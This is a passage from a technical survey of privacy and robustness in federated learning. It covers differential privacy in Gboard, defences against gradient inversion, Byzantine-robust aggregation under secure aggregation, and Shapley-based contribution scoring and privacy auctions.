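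The noise had little effect on quality. In live tests in US English, Indian English and Brazilian Portuguese, the private models predicted the next word 0.1 to 0.4% more accurately than the non-private neural networks they replaced. Users picked the suggestions slightly less often in US English and slightly more often in the other two. Training first on public web text saved about 1,000 rounds.

Large cohorts also made it possible to add more noise with little change in accuracy. A run with 500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 0.54 had about the same accuracy as one with 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7, because the noise in the average was the same size. But with larger cohorts, each phone participates more often. With a million phones and 6,500 per round, the average gap between a phone's appearances can be at most 153 rounds.

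The table shows how this affects four production models from 2024, comparing an earlier form of correlated noise with BLT. Accuracy is the share of next words predicted correctly, and δ is 10⁻¹⁰.

| Language | Estimated phones | Earlier noise: ε | Accuracy | BLT: ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 1.32 | 13.8% | 0.98 | 14.0% |
| Indonesian | 8.9 million | 9.29 | 5.8% | 3.93 | 5.9% |
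| Spanish (Spain) | 4.2 million | 4.82 | 14.1% | 3.46 | 14.0% |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.8 million | 11.27 | 13.6% | 8.19 | 13.7% |

The two Portuguese models trained with BLT also had roughly twice as many phones per round, so the better noise explains only part of their improvement. With the original numbers of phones per round, BLT gave ε values of 1.25 in Brazil and 10.19 in Portugal.

Because the server added the noise, these values apply only to the released models. Xu and colleagues used secure aggregation for two of the 2023 models, for US English and Spanish, but it was notably slower. Even with secure aggregation, the server received the exact sum before adding noise, so it could have used any of the attacks on sums described earlier.

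### Noise that also limits the server

Google has used distributed noise for Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that predicts which text a user wants to select. *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) describes this as the first deployed federated system with a formal guarantee against an honest-but-curious server. Phones clip their updates and add discrete noise, and secure aggregation reveals only the noisy sum. The system needs just 12 bits per parameter. It also protects performance statistics in the same way.

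But Hartmann and Kairouz put ε "in the hundreds". With ε = 100, one outcome could be about 10⁴³ times as likely with a client's data as without it, so the formal limit means very little in practice. They therefore also tested how well the model memorised unusual training examples, and found that even small amounts of noise reduced this memorisation by more than half. However, they tested only the trained model, and the server sees much more, including the noisy sum from every round. A malicious server could also get around the protection by adding fake clients that contribute no noise.

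Until recently, Google's small ε values applied only to outsiders, and its guarantee against the server was very weak. The trusted hardware now used for Gboard narrows this gap by running the program that adds central noise inside protected processors, so the operator sees only results that already contain the noise. The operator can still see which phones' encrypted uploads each round uses, so the guarantee can't rely on keeping that selection secret.

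Daly and colleagues compared an English model trained this way with the production model in a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group. The new model had ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the production model, and there was no significant change in typing speed or in how often users corrected words. They don't give ε, but the conversions for other Gboard models suggest about 4 for the new model and 7.5 for the production model, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Training the new model took three weeks instead of two months.

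The improvement in ρ comes from better scheduling. The older system had to use whichever phones were available. The new one collects the uploads first and then spaces them out as evenly as possible. In another English training run, this reduced the maximum number of times a phone appeared in 5,000 rounds from eight to three, and increased the minimum gap between appearances from 561 rounds to 1,822. To reach ρ = 0.232, the new schedule needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, while the old one needed 9.54.

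The hardware also has to stop the operator from running the same round twice. Releasing the same sum again with different noise reveals more about it, and with enough repeats the operator could average out the noise. Suppose a program releases a model every 10 rounds and fails during round 206. The system lets it resume from the state saved after any round from 200 to 205, but not from an earlier round, because the program could then release round 200's model again with new noise.

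Before a phone uploads anything, it checks that the training program and the software that controls the decryption keys appear in a public log. Outsiders can read the program there and check that it clips and adds noise as promised. So far, Google has used the system for models with up to 10 million parameters. Meta's Papaya system uses trusted hardware only to aggregate the updates, which phones still compute.

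Google uses similar hardware to collect statistics. InfoQ (2025) reports that the hardware helps find new words for Gboard in over 900 languages. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) applies it to data from generative AI features on users' devices. Slides for a 2026 USENIX conference give a user-level ε of 1 for finding which labels occur in such data, a much simpler task than training a model.

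### Perturbations without a guarantee

Many proposed defences change updates just enough to defeat known reconstruction attacks. They usually reduce accuracy less than differential privacy does, but they don't limit what a server could learn with a different attack. For example, Dimitrov and colleagues tested their own attack against noise that set no such limit.

Wang and Su (2026), in *TIP*, add noise only where they expect it to matter most. Each client uses one image per class to find the 10% of convolutional channels that contribute most to the model's predictions. It then adds noise to the high-frequency part of those channels' weights, on the theory that reconstruction depends on fine detail that is mostly unnecessary for classification. They report unrecognisable reconstructions and accuracy close to that of a model trained without noise.

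The paper's formula for the amount of noise comes from differential privacy, but most of the update contains no noise, so the privacy guarantee doesn't apply. The updates for fully connected layers, for instance, go to the server unchanged. After a single step on one example, the server could recover the input to such a layer by division, and could usually read the label from the last layer's update.

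*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) proposes NODE, a method that adds noise only at right angles to the gradient. Ordinary noise doesn't shrink as the gradient gets smaller, so it can keep the model from settling at the best solution. NODE is meant to avoid this. It keeps a fixed angle between the true gradient and the one the client sends, so training still moves in a useful direction.

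That fixed angle can itself reveal information about the client's gradient. Suppose the true gradient is (3, 4) and the client adds the perpendicular vector (−4, 3) to get (−1, 7). The angle between the true gradient and the result is 45 degrees. Suppose the server knows that the angle is always 45 degrees and suspects that the gradient was either (3, 4) or (4, 3). The second makes an angle of about 61 degrees with (−1, 7), so the server can rule it out. Differential privacy would prevent the server from ruling out a gradient with certainty, except with probability δ.

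Ren and Zhang prove a form of safety in which any input whose gradient exactly matches the altered one is far from the real input. This covers an attacker who treats the altered gradient as genuine. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and adjusts the attack to it. For example, if a client sends only the largest entries of its gradient, the attacker can compare just those entries. Another defence, Soteria, masks part of the gradient of one fully connected layer, and an attacker can leave that layer out of the comparison.

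Such attacks have often succeeded. Wang and Su report that adaptive attackers have recovered private data even from updates with most entries removed, and Ren and Zhang say that many existing defences struggle against these attackers. Ren and Zhang also found an error in an earlier method meant to send gradients at right angles to the true one. Its gradients still pointed partly in the true direction, and after Ren and Zhang corrected the error, training could fail.

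*A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes HyperFL++, a system that changes what clients share instead of adding noise. Each client has a second network, called a hypernetwork, that generates most of the main model's weights from a private list of numbers. The client sends only the hypernetwork's parameters and keeps the list and the main model's final layer, so the server lacks much of what gradient matching needs, including the model the client trained. Guo and colleagues report accuracy comparable to FedAvg. But the parameters that clients send still depend on their data, and without noise, no differential privacy guarantee limits what a new attack could extract from them.

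## Aggregation rules that must compare clients' updates

Secure aggregation hides sabotaged updates as well as honest ones, and a plain average gives a saboteur almost unlimited influence. If three clients send updates of 1, 2 and 3 and a fourth sends 100, the mean is 26.5. The fourth client could raise the mean to 1,000 by sending 3,994 instead.

Researchers call clients Byzantine if they may send anything, whether because of a software fault or an attack. Some attackers want to ruin the model, while others plant a backdoor, which makes the model give an answer the attacker has chosen on inputs with a certain pattern and work normally on the rest.

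### Replacing the average

Robust aggregation rules limit how far a few clients can move the result. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. A norm bound shrinks or rejects any update longer than a fixed length.

Krum compares whole updates. For an assumed maximum of f hostile clients among n, the server adds up each update's distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the lowest total. Multi-Krum averages several updates with low totals.

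| Rule | Result for 1, 2, 3 and 100 |
|---|---|
| Mean | 26.5 |
| Median | 2.5 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 2.5 |
| Krum, expecting one hostile client | 1, 2 or 3 (a tie) |
| Mean after shrinking updates to a length of at most 5 | 2.75 |

A common definition of robustness compares the rule's output F with the mean x̄ of the honest updates:

‖F − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the honest clients).

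In the example, the honest mean is 2 and the average squared distance from it is 2/3. The median's squared error is 0.25, so κ = 0.375 is enough here. No κ works for the plain mean, because its error has no limit.

The guarantee is weaker when honest clients differ a lot. A hospital with unusual patients can look like an attacker, and a real attacker is harder to detect. Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026) point out in *Giskard* that the noise each client adds for differential privacy has the same effect, because it spreads out the honest updates.

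*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) compared FedAvg with a trimmed mean as the share of hostile clients rose from 0 to 35%. Both rules stayed close to normal accuracy when fewer than about 20% of clients were hostile. FedAvg's accuracy had fallen to 32% by the time 35% were hostile. The trimmed mean's accuracy declined more gradually until the hostile share approached 30%, the limit set by its trimming.

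### Why the sum is not enough

A server cannot calculate the median of clients' updates from their sum. For example, the updates 1, 2, 3 and 100 add up to 106, as do 26, 26, 27 and 27, but the first set has a median of 2.5 and the second a median of 26.5. A server that computes a median or trimmed mean, or runs Krum, in the ordinary way needs each client's individual update, and it can then run all the attacks on individual clients described earlier.

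Cryptographic methods can compute these rules on hidden numbers, but comparisons are slow. A computer comparing two ordinary numbers can stop at the first digit where they differ, but with hidden numbers it has to process every digit, because stopping early would reveal something about them. Sorting thousands of clients' values for every parameter takes a huge number of these comparisons.

Some systems therefore let the server see individual updates. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026), the server excludes updates that point in a different direction from the sum of all updates, then publishes a proof that it did so correctly. The average loss of accuracy under attack was below 4%. The proof hides both the updates and the number of rejected clients from outsiders, but the server receives every update unprotected.

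In one voting scheme, each client sends only the sign of each entry in its gradient, and the majority decides which way the corresponding parameter moves. Joo, Hong and Shin (2026) note in *TIERSECAGG* that secure aggregation would give the server the exact tally as well as the winning sign. If the vote is unanimous, the tally reveals every client's sign. Their protocol shows the server only the winning sign for each cluster of devices.

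### Proving that an update is short

A norm bound is the easiest rule to combine with secure aggregation, because the server can check each update separately and still needs only the sum. Each client has to prove that its hidden update is within the bound. Under differential privacy, clients already clip their updates, but a hostile client can skip that step, and the server can't detect this from a masked message.

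The usual solution is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a client convince the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The client publishes a commitment, which hides its update and prevents it from changing the update later, and proves that the update is within the bound. The server learns only the sum and which clients failed. An honest client clips its update to the bound first and always passes, so its proof reveals nothing about the update.

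These proofs can be very large. In *RoFL* (2021), a client with 262,000 parameters sent 75 megabytes, 72 times the size of the unprotected update, to prove a bound on the update's overall length. A bound on the largest entry took 51 megabytes. *RoFL* also has to abandon the whole aggregation if it detects a malicious client, so one attacker can block training.

*Armadillo*, the three-exchange protocol described earlier, removes such clients and continues. Ma and colleagues report that a client sends 660 kilobytes for an update of about 16,000 entries, roughly 20 times the update's size in 16-bit numbers, and computes for about 15 seconds. In simulations with 1,000 clients, an aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for ACORN-robust. They designed it for small models and consider large language models out of scope.

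Clients can avoid the large proofs if there are two servers that don't collude. In *PRECAD* (2021), each client splits its update between the servers, which jointly check the clipping bound and learn only whether it holds. This bound limits both an attacker's influence and the noise needed for differential privacy.

### Whether a length bound is enough

Ma and colleagues call norm bounds a highly pragmatic first line of defence. They cite *RoFL*'s experiments, in which such bounds stopped many severe attacks. They also cite an analysis in which a bound at the 90th percentile of honest updates' norms almost eliminated attacks that rely on scaling up an update. They acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks can evade these bounds.

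The case for norm bounds is stronger in large deployments. With 6,500 equally weighted phones per round, as in the Japanese Gboard model, one phone can move the average by at most 1/6,500 of the bound. An attacker would need to control about 85,000 of that model's 8.5 million phones to supply 1% of a typical cohort. In the earlier example of five hospitals, one hospital can move the average by a fifth of the bound.

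However, a bound on the length of updates doesn't restrict their direction. Suppose honest updates are all as long as the bound but mostly cancel, so that their average is a tenth as long. If 9% of the clients send full-length updates in the direction opposite to that average, they stop training almost completely. If 1% do, they slow training by about a tenth. A backdoor can need even fewer clients, because it can use parameters that honest clients hardly change. If 1% of the clients push such a parameter the same way in every round, they can move it by up to ten times the bound in 1,000 rounds, unless honest training pushes it back.

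More complicated rules don't necessarily solve this problem. In *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, the median and trimmed mean did not effectively stop attackers who took part repeatedly, and none of the robust rules tested reliably stopped attacks that optimise the backdoor's trigger pattern. This weakens the argument for giving the server access to individual updates in a large phone deployment. With only a few hospitals, however, a norm bound alone is a poor defence because each member has so much influence.

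### Distances between hidden updates

Krum needs only the distances between updates, and clients can compute these on secret shares. Suppose two clients hide the updates 3 and 7 using the lines 3 + 2x and 7 + 5x. At x = 1, 2 and 3, the shares differ by 7, 10 and 13, whose squares are 49, 100 and 169. These squares lie on the curve 16 + 24x + 9x², which equals 16 at x = 0, the squared distance between 3 and 7. For updates with more than one entry, each client holding shares adds up the squared differences over all the entries.

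*Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (2020) used this idea in a system called BREA. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) reduced the communication required. Its server recovers all the pairwise distances, runs multi-Krum and tells all the clients which updates it selected. The clients then add up their shares of those updates, so the server gets only the sum.

In the running example, multi-Krum might select 1, 2 and 3, whose sum is 6. From this sum and the distances between all four updates, the server can work out that the updates were either 1, 2, 3 and 100 or 3, 2, 1 and −96. With millions of parameters, far more arrangements fit, because rotating all the updates together leaves the distances unchanged. But the server still learns which clients have similar updates, and it can use the distances to test guesses about particular updates.

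*Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (2020) uses two servers. As long as they don't pool their data, one learns the distances between clients' updates and the other learns only the weighted sum of the updates.

*Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) adapts the method to clients with different kinds of data. Before applying Krum, the protocol replaces each update with the average of itself and its nearest neighbours. With one hostile client expected, the updates 1, 2 and 3 each become 2, and 100 becomes 35. Krum then returns 2, the mean of the honest updates. The clients also add shared random numbers to their distance shares, because the other coefficients of the curve, such as 24 and 9 above, could reveal additional information.

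In Egger and Bitar's scheme, the server learns the distances between all the updates and between all the mixtures, along with the final result. They prove that it learns nothing else, provided no client colludes with it. Each client's communication grows with the model's size times the square of the number of clients. To send less data, clients can replace the full gradient with a few numbers describing how the loss changes in random directions.

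Comparison data that seems harmless can also expose whole updates. *DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) identified such a flaw in LSFL, an earlier two-server system. Suppose two clients have updates of 4 and 10. Each client sends one number to each server, and the two numbers average to its update. The first client sends 7 to the first server and 1 to the second, while the second client sends 5 and 15. To help detect outliers, the second server halves the numbers it received, subtracts the overall average of 7, and sends the results, −6.5 and 0.5, to the first server.

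If the first client now tells the first server that its other number was 1, that server can compute the average, 0.5 + 6.5 = 7. It can then compute the second client's missing number, 2 × (0.5 + 7) = 15, and that client's update, (5 + 15)/2 = 10. The same calculation reveals every other client's update, however many clients there are.

### Robust rules over groups

The server can also run secure aggregation within small groups and apply a robust rule to the group averages. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo, 2021) calls this method SHARE. If six clients have updates of 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 100 and form consecutive pairs, the server sees averages of 1.5, 2 and 51 and can take their median, 2. The server learns each group's average and which groups look suspicious, in addition to the overall sum.

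Larger groups hide each client better but tolerate fewer attackers, because one hostile client can spoil its whole group. A median over 60 clients can withstand 29 attackers, but a median over 20 groups of three can withstand only nine in the worst case. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 60 clients, 12 of which trained on wrong labels, the trimmed mean and Krum worked with groups of three but became less accurate with larger ones.

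SHARE can regroup the same updates several times in one round, so that an honest client grouped with an attacker once still contributes in another grouping. This gives the server several sums of the same updates, which creates the risk described earlier. With 60 clients in groups of three, four groupings produce 80 sums, which can be enough to solve for all 60 updates. Velicheti and colleagues acknowledge that each regrouping makes the server more likely to recover an update.

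*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) uses overlapping groups of clients to identify attackers. The server tests each group's model on its own small dataset and works out which clients best explain the poor results. This requires one secure aggregation per group in the testing round.

The privacy guarantee depends on the smallest number of clients whose updates appear in any combination of the group sums. For example, suppose there are five clients, with clients 1, 2 and 4 in one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 in another. Each group sum covers three clients. Subtracting one sum from the other removes client 2's update and leaves a combination of the other four. The smallest number is therefore three, so the guarantee is the same as for secure aggregation over three clients rather than five.

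That proof accounts for only the group sums. After testing, the server also requests a sum over the clients it accepted. If it rejected only client 4, that sum would include clients 1, 2, 3 and 5. Subtracting the second group's sum would then reveal client 1's update exactly.

*DSFL* uses both groups and two servers, and keeps a running credit for each participant based on how far their updates deviate. Herath and colleagues report 97.15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in tests with up to 30% hostile clients, and an overhead of 55.9 milliseconds and 1,088 kilobytes per round.

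### Finding a median by counting

Touat and colleagues have clients do the comparisons themselves, which avoids hidden comparisons. Each client receives a test value and answers 1 if its own value is at or below it and 0 otherwise. A secure sum of the answers shows which half of the range contains the median, and the next test value splits that half. If the clients hold 1, 2, 3 and 100 and the range is 0 to 128, the first test value is 64 and the count is 3, so the search continues below 64. It converges on 3, one of the two middle values.

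A hostile client can change each count by at most one, because the protocol checks that every answer is 0 or 1. *Giskard* has no central server. Small committees of participants add up the answers, add noise and reveal only the noisy counts for each parameter. It tolerates up to a quarter of participants being hostile, and Touat and colleagues tested it with up to a million participants. The busiest participant sent nearly 1,000 times less data than the busiest participant in the closest competing system.

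The noise makes this method much better suited to large groups. For values between −1 and 1 and a precision of 0.001, each training round takes 11 counts per parameter. With the 7,850-parameter digit model, 100 rounds and a total privacy loss of ρ = 1, the paper's formula gives the noise in each count a standard deviation of about 2,080. This standard deviation equals 0.2% of the group size for a million participants and 21% for 10,000.

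### When the result is one client's update

Krum can weaken privacy even if cryptography hides everything except its result. It keeps a single client's update, so anyone with the old and new models can recover that update by subtracting the old from the new and dividing by the server's known step size. Averaging would mix the update with those of the other clients in the cohort. Multi-Krum avoids exposing a single update by combining several, as do Egger and Bitar's mixtures.

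In *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied a malicious client that combines sabotage with data reconstruction. The client sends harmful updates to keep the shared model poorly trained, because such models reveal more about their training data, and then applies gradient inversion to the changes in the model. Of the three kinds of sabotage tested with ten clients on MNIST, reversing the direction of the client's updates gave the most accurate reconstructions. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 81.4% to 48.1%. A curious server could benefit from the same sabotage while still following the protocol.

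Robust rules often made reconstruction easier, even when the attacker only observed. Yue and colleagues attribute this partly to fewer clients contributing to the result. A badly matched defence improved the reconstructed images by 10 to 15%. But on Fashion-MNIST, the median suppressed the reversed updates and made reconstruction harder.

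## Measuring and rewarding clients' contributions

A server that compares clients' updates to reject bad ones could also use the comparison to reward clients that send good ones. Collecting data and training on it cost money, and competitors may refuse to cooperate until they agree on how to divide the benefits. *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning* (Wang, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of insurance companies that jointly train a model to predict financial risk and need a fair way to split the earnings.

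FedAvg weights each client by its share of the training examples, which is a poor measure of its contribution. Each client reports its own count and can exaggerate it, and under secure aggregation the server receives only the total across clients. The weight also ignores data quality, so a hospital with 10,000 badly labelled scans gets ten times the weight of one with 1,000 carefully labelled ones.

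### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

A more direct measure of a client's contribution is how much it improves the model. Suppose every possible combination of three hospitals trains its own model from the same starting model. The table gives each trained model's gain in accuracy over the starting model.

| Clients | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A | 20 |
| B | 20 |
| C | 10 |
| A and B | 30 |
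| A and C | 28 |
| B and C | 28 |
| A, B and C | 34 |

A client's leave-one-out value is the gain with everyone minus the gain without that client. This is 34 − 28 = 6 for both A and B, and 34 − 30 = 4 for C. The values add up to only 16 of the 34 points because the hospitals can partly replace each other. Two clients with identical data might both score zero, since removing either one alone would change nothing.

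The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, accounts for this overlap. If the clients join one at a time, each earns credit for the gain when it joins. A client's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Three clients can join in six orders. C adds 10 points when it joins first, 8 when it joins second and 4 when it joins last, with two orders for each position, so its average is 7.3. A adds 20 points when it joins first (two orders), 10 when it follows only B, 18 when it follows only C, and 6 when it joins last (two orders). Its average is 80/6 = 13.3, and B's is the same. The three values add up to 34.

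For N clients, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where v(S) is the gain from a group S, and the sum covers every group without client i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that the Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties: the values add up to the total gain, clients with equal effects get equal values, a client that never adds anything gets zero, and values for two measures of performance can be added together. The drawback is that the number of separately trained models grows quickly. Three clients require seven models, 10 require 1,023 and 20 require more than a million.

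Wang and colleagues avoid the extra training by reusing updates from a single run. In each round, the server combines the updates from every subset of the cohort, tests the resulting models and computes each client's Shapley value for that round. It then sums each client's values over all rounds. A cohort of 10 clients still produces 1,023 models per round, so they estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which clients can be added.

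Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 used 100 clients, with 10 taking part in each round. Twenty of the clients had some wrong labels. Leave-one-out and Shapley values were about equally good at finding these 20 when all clients had similar data, but Shapley values were better when their data differed. Shapley values were also better at finding clients that planted a backdoor.

However, the method is biased toward clients that happened to take part in early rounds, when the model improves most. Rescaling the values so that rounds counted more equally made bad clients easier to find, but the values no longer added up to the total gain. In another test, Wang and colleagues repeated the training without each round's lowest-valued clients. On uneven MNIST data, leave-one-out was sometimes the better way to choose which clients to drop.

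### What the scores reveal

Wang and colleagues describe a server that collects only an aggregate of the updates, but their algorithm takes each client's update as an input. In plain FedAvg, the server already has these updates. *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (2025) likewise requires the server to test every returned model on the server's own validation data.

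This kind of scoring would undo the protection of secure aggregation. To compute C's leave-one-out value, the server needs the sum of all three clients' updates and the sum of A's and B's alone, and the difference between them is C's update. Scoring all N clients this way takes N + 1 sums and reveals every update.

The scores reveal information about clients even if the server never sees their updates. A hospital's low score may mean that its labels are poor or that its patients resemble another hospital's. A score also depends on who else took part. In the example, A's Shapley value is 15 if only A and B train together but 13.3 if C joins them, so A might detect C's presence from its own score. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) demonstrated this kind of attack on scores for individual records, using variations in the scores to infer whether another record was in the dataset.

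### Computing Shapley values under encryption

Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa (2022), in *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, developed two ways to compute Shapley values without showing the server any updates. They also hide the test data, which hospitals may not want to share. The first, HESV, uses one server and homomorphic encryption:

1. The clients share an encryption key and a decryption key. They send the server their local models and test data in encrypted form.
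2. For each round, the server averages the encrypted models of every subset of clients.
3. It runs the encrypted test data through each average. It can compute a network's linear layers this way, but not activation functions such as ReLU. For those, it sends the numbers to a client, which decrypts them, applies the function and returns the result in encrypted form.
4. A client decrypts the comparison between the predictions and the true labels, and tells the server how many were correct. The server computes the Shapley values from these counts.

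Multiplying two encrypted numbers is very slow. The second method, SecSV, avoids this by splitting the test data into random shares for two servers, so that each server multiplies encrypted models by unencrypted numbers. It also skips any test example that two models both classify correctly, on the assumption that their average will also classify it correctly. Zheng and colleagues proved that this assumption holds for linear classifiers, and it was rarely wrong for neural networks.

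In the experiments, five clients trained for ten rounds, which produced 310 models to test. The table shows the total computing time on one workstation. The first and last columns were calculated from the reported speed-ups.

| Task | No encryption | One server | Two servers, with skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, linear classifier | 2.6 minutes | 73 minutes | 10 minutes |
| MNIST digits, convolutional network | 17 minutes | 76 hours | 3 hours |
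| Gene regulation, recurrent network | 2.4 hours | 114 hours | 10 hours |

Processing the ten rounds in parallel made the one-server method about ten times faster. But each additional client roughly doubles the number of models, so both methods suit only small consortia.

The server still learns how well every subset's model performs. In the two-server version, it also learns which test examples each model classified correctly, though not what those examples contain. Every client has the decryption key, so a single client could expose all the local models by giving the server that key. Zheng and colleagues assume that nobody colludes. They also acknowledge that the Shapley values themselves carry information about the clients' models and test data, which encrypting the calculation cannot prevent.

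### Scoring clients without their updates

The quality ranking by Pejó and colleagues, which uses only attendance and the shared model's accuracy, takes much less computation. It needs one accuracy test per round and no cooperation from clients. They also tested it on misbehaving clients. A client that reversed its updates ended 23 to 27 points below the honest clients in a group of five, but only 1 to 5 points below in a group of 100. Clients that sent all zeros to get the model without contributing were harder to detect. In a group of 25, a single one scored 0 to 7 points below the others.

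Leave-one-out values, which require individual updates, gave a more accurate ranking than this method, especially in larger groups. The method also can't tell apart clients that all take part in every round, as hospitals in a consortium often do.

Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, designed scores for that situation. Each client knows its own update and the shared model, so it can work out what the model would be with only that update, or with every update except that one. The client tests these models on a shared test set and reports the results. To get leave-one-out values this way, the server has to trust the results that clients report about themselves.

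Their first score, Fair-Private, averages a client's leave-one-out value with the gain from that client alone, then rescales the averages to add up to the total gain. In the three-hospital example, the averages are (6 + 20)/2 = 13 for A, 13 for B and (4 + 10)/2 = 7 for C. After rescaling, they are 13.4, 13.4 and 7.2, very close to the Shapley values. A dishonest client can still inflate its own score.

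The second score, Everybody-Else, prevents this by scoring each client using only the other clients' reports. Each client reports how much the others gain without it, and how much more the whole group gains than that client does alone. A reports 28 and 14, a total of 42. B's total is also 42, and C's is 30 + 24 = 54. Each client then gets the sum of the other two clients' totals, which is 96 for A and B and 84 for C. After rescaling, the scores are 11.8 for A and B and 10.3 for C.

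The order is still right, but C gets about 40% more than its Shapley value. A client that adds nothing also gets paid, and in one of the paper's examples it receives a quarter of the total. Clients can't raise their own scores directly, but they can lower other clients' scores by reporting false numbers.

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues simulated nine clients with three sets of medical images and CIFAR-10. They compared each score's ranking of the clients with the ranking from true Shapley values, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.48 to 0.75 for leave-one-out and 0.83 to 0.98 for the two new scores. Agreement with Shapley values computed from each round's updates fell as the number of clients grew, but was still at least 0.84 with 15 clients.

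The updates stay hidden, but the server receives performance figures from each named client. The paper's definition of compatibility with secure aggregation restricts which models a score can depend on but does not limit what the score reveals, which depends on the test set. If the test set contained only one person's record, the figures would show how well each client's update fits that record, which is what the server needs for a source inference attack. In a large, representative test set, one record has little effect on the figures.

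### Paying clients for lost privacy

Another approach pays clients for the privacy they give up, measured by the ε they accept. *Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2010) started this line of research. In the paper, a hospital already holds a yes-or-no fact about each of n people, and an analyst with a fixed budget wants to estimate how many answers are yes. Each person names a price per unit of ε. The auction buys from the k people with the lowest prices, and each has a privacy loss of ε = 1/(n − k). Buying from more people makes the estimate more accurate but increases each seller's privacy loss.

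Suppose ten people ask for $1, $2 and so on up to $10 per unit of privacy loss (ε), and the budget is $10. With six sellers, ε is 1/4, so the sixth needs $6 × 1/4 = $1.50, and an equal share of the budget, $1.67, covers that. With seven sellers, ε is 1/3 and the seventh needs $2.33, but an equal share is only $1.43. The auction therefore buys from six people and pays each $1.67. The analyst gets the number of yes answers among the six, plus 2 as a guess for the other four, plus random noise. Ghosh and Roth proved that nobody can gain by misstating their price.

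The prices people ask can be sensitive too. For example, if a woman raises her price after visiting a cancer specialist, the increase suggests a diagnosis. This auction pays only for the use of the yes-or-no fact, not for what the price reveals.

Ghosh and Roth proved that if prices have no upper limit, an auction can't compensate people for the privacy they lose through both their data and their prices and still produce a useful estimate. Any useful estimate requires the participants' ε values to add up to at least ln(4/3), or about 0.29, so the total payment must be at least 0.29 times the lowest price per unit of ε. But the analyst sees the total payment, so differential privacy has to cover it as well. Under their definition, which has no δ, a payment that is impossible with one set of prices must be impossible with every other set. Every finite payment is impossible when prices are high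 enough, so no finite payment is possible at any prices. A limit on prices avoids this problem, but people who value their privacy more than the limit will stay out, and their data may differ from everyone else's.

Researchers also disagree about what people should be paid for. *Take it or Leave it* (2012) describes proposals that measure the privacy cost by ε, by mutual information or by the particular result released.

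*FL-Market* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2021) adapts the auction to federated learning, without a trusted party to hold the data. Before each round, clients tell a broker the largest ε they will accept, their privacy price and how many examples they have. The broker sets each client's ε and payment, and each client adds the corresponding noise to its gradient before sending it. The broker sees only noisy gradients, but it sees the bids without any protection. The analysis assumes that clients never overstate how much data they have, because it treats overstating it as infinitely costly to them.

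*FL-Market* also shows that weighting clients by data size can leave more noise in the average than necessary. Suppose two clients have equally many examples, but one adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the other 3. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of 1.58 with equal weights and 0.95 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. But the unequal weights make the average less representative of the second client's data, so the broker has to balance that error against the noise.

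Under newer proposals, the server still learns something about clients' preferences. *Privacy as Commodity* (2026) requires an auction in which clients do best by truthfully reporting both their price and their ε limit, so whoever runs it learns both. *JSAM* (2026) describes contracts as an alternative, in which the server offers a menu of rewards and can learn from which one each client picks. If a client takes $1 for ε = 1 over $3 for ε = 2, the server learns that the client would want more than $2 extra to raise ε from 1 to 2.

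In *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2025), clients earn tokens, which they need to buy the updated model. Each client commits to one ε for all of training, and a higher ε earns more tokens. The server doesn't need to know how much each client values privacy, but it can draw conclusions from the ε each one chooses.

### Free-riding through noise

Without payments or rules, clients have a reason to add too much noise, because each gets all the privacy benefit of its own noise while everyone shares the damage to the model. Suppose a client that reduces its noise loses 3 units of privacy and improves the model by an amount worth 1 unit to each of ten clients. The client would lose 3 and gain 1, so it keeps the noise. If all ten reduced their noise, each would lose 3 and gain 10.

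Hong and Duan (2023), in *Regulating Clients' Noise Adding in Federated Learning without Verification*, proved that when clients selfishly choose how much noise to add, their total cost can be arbitrarily many times the lowest possible total. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Privacy-Aware Client Sampling in Federated Learning* (2024) reached a similar result for servers that pick noise-adding clients at random.

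Hong and Duan's solution charges each client in proportion to the squared distance between its noisy parameters and the average, and gives it a fixed refund. If three clients send 2, 3 and 10, the average is 5 and the squared distances are 9, 4 and 25. A client that adds a lot of noise is likely to be far from the average and pay more. In their model, the right prices lead clients to choose the amounts of noise that are best for the group, and the refunds balance the charges on average.

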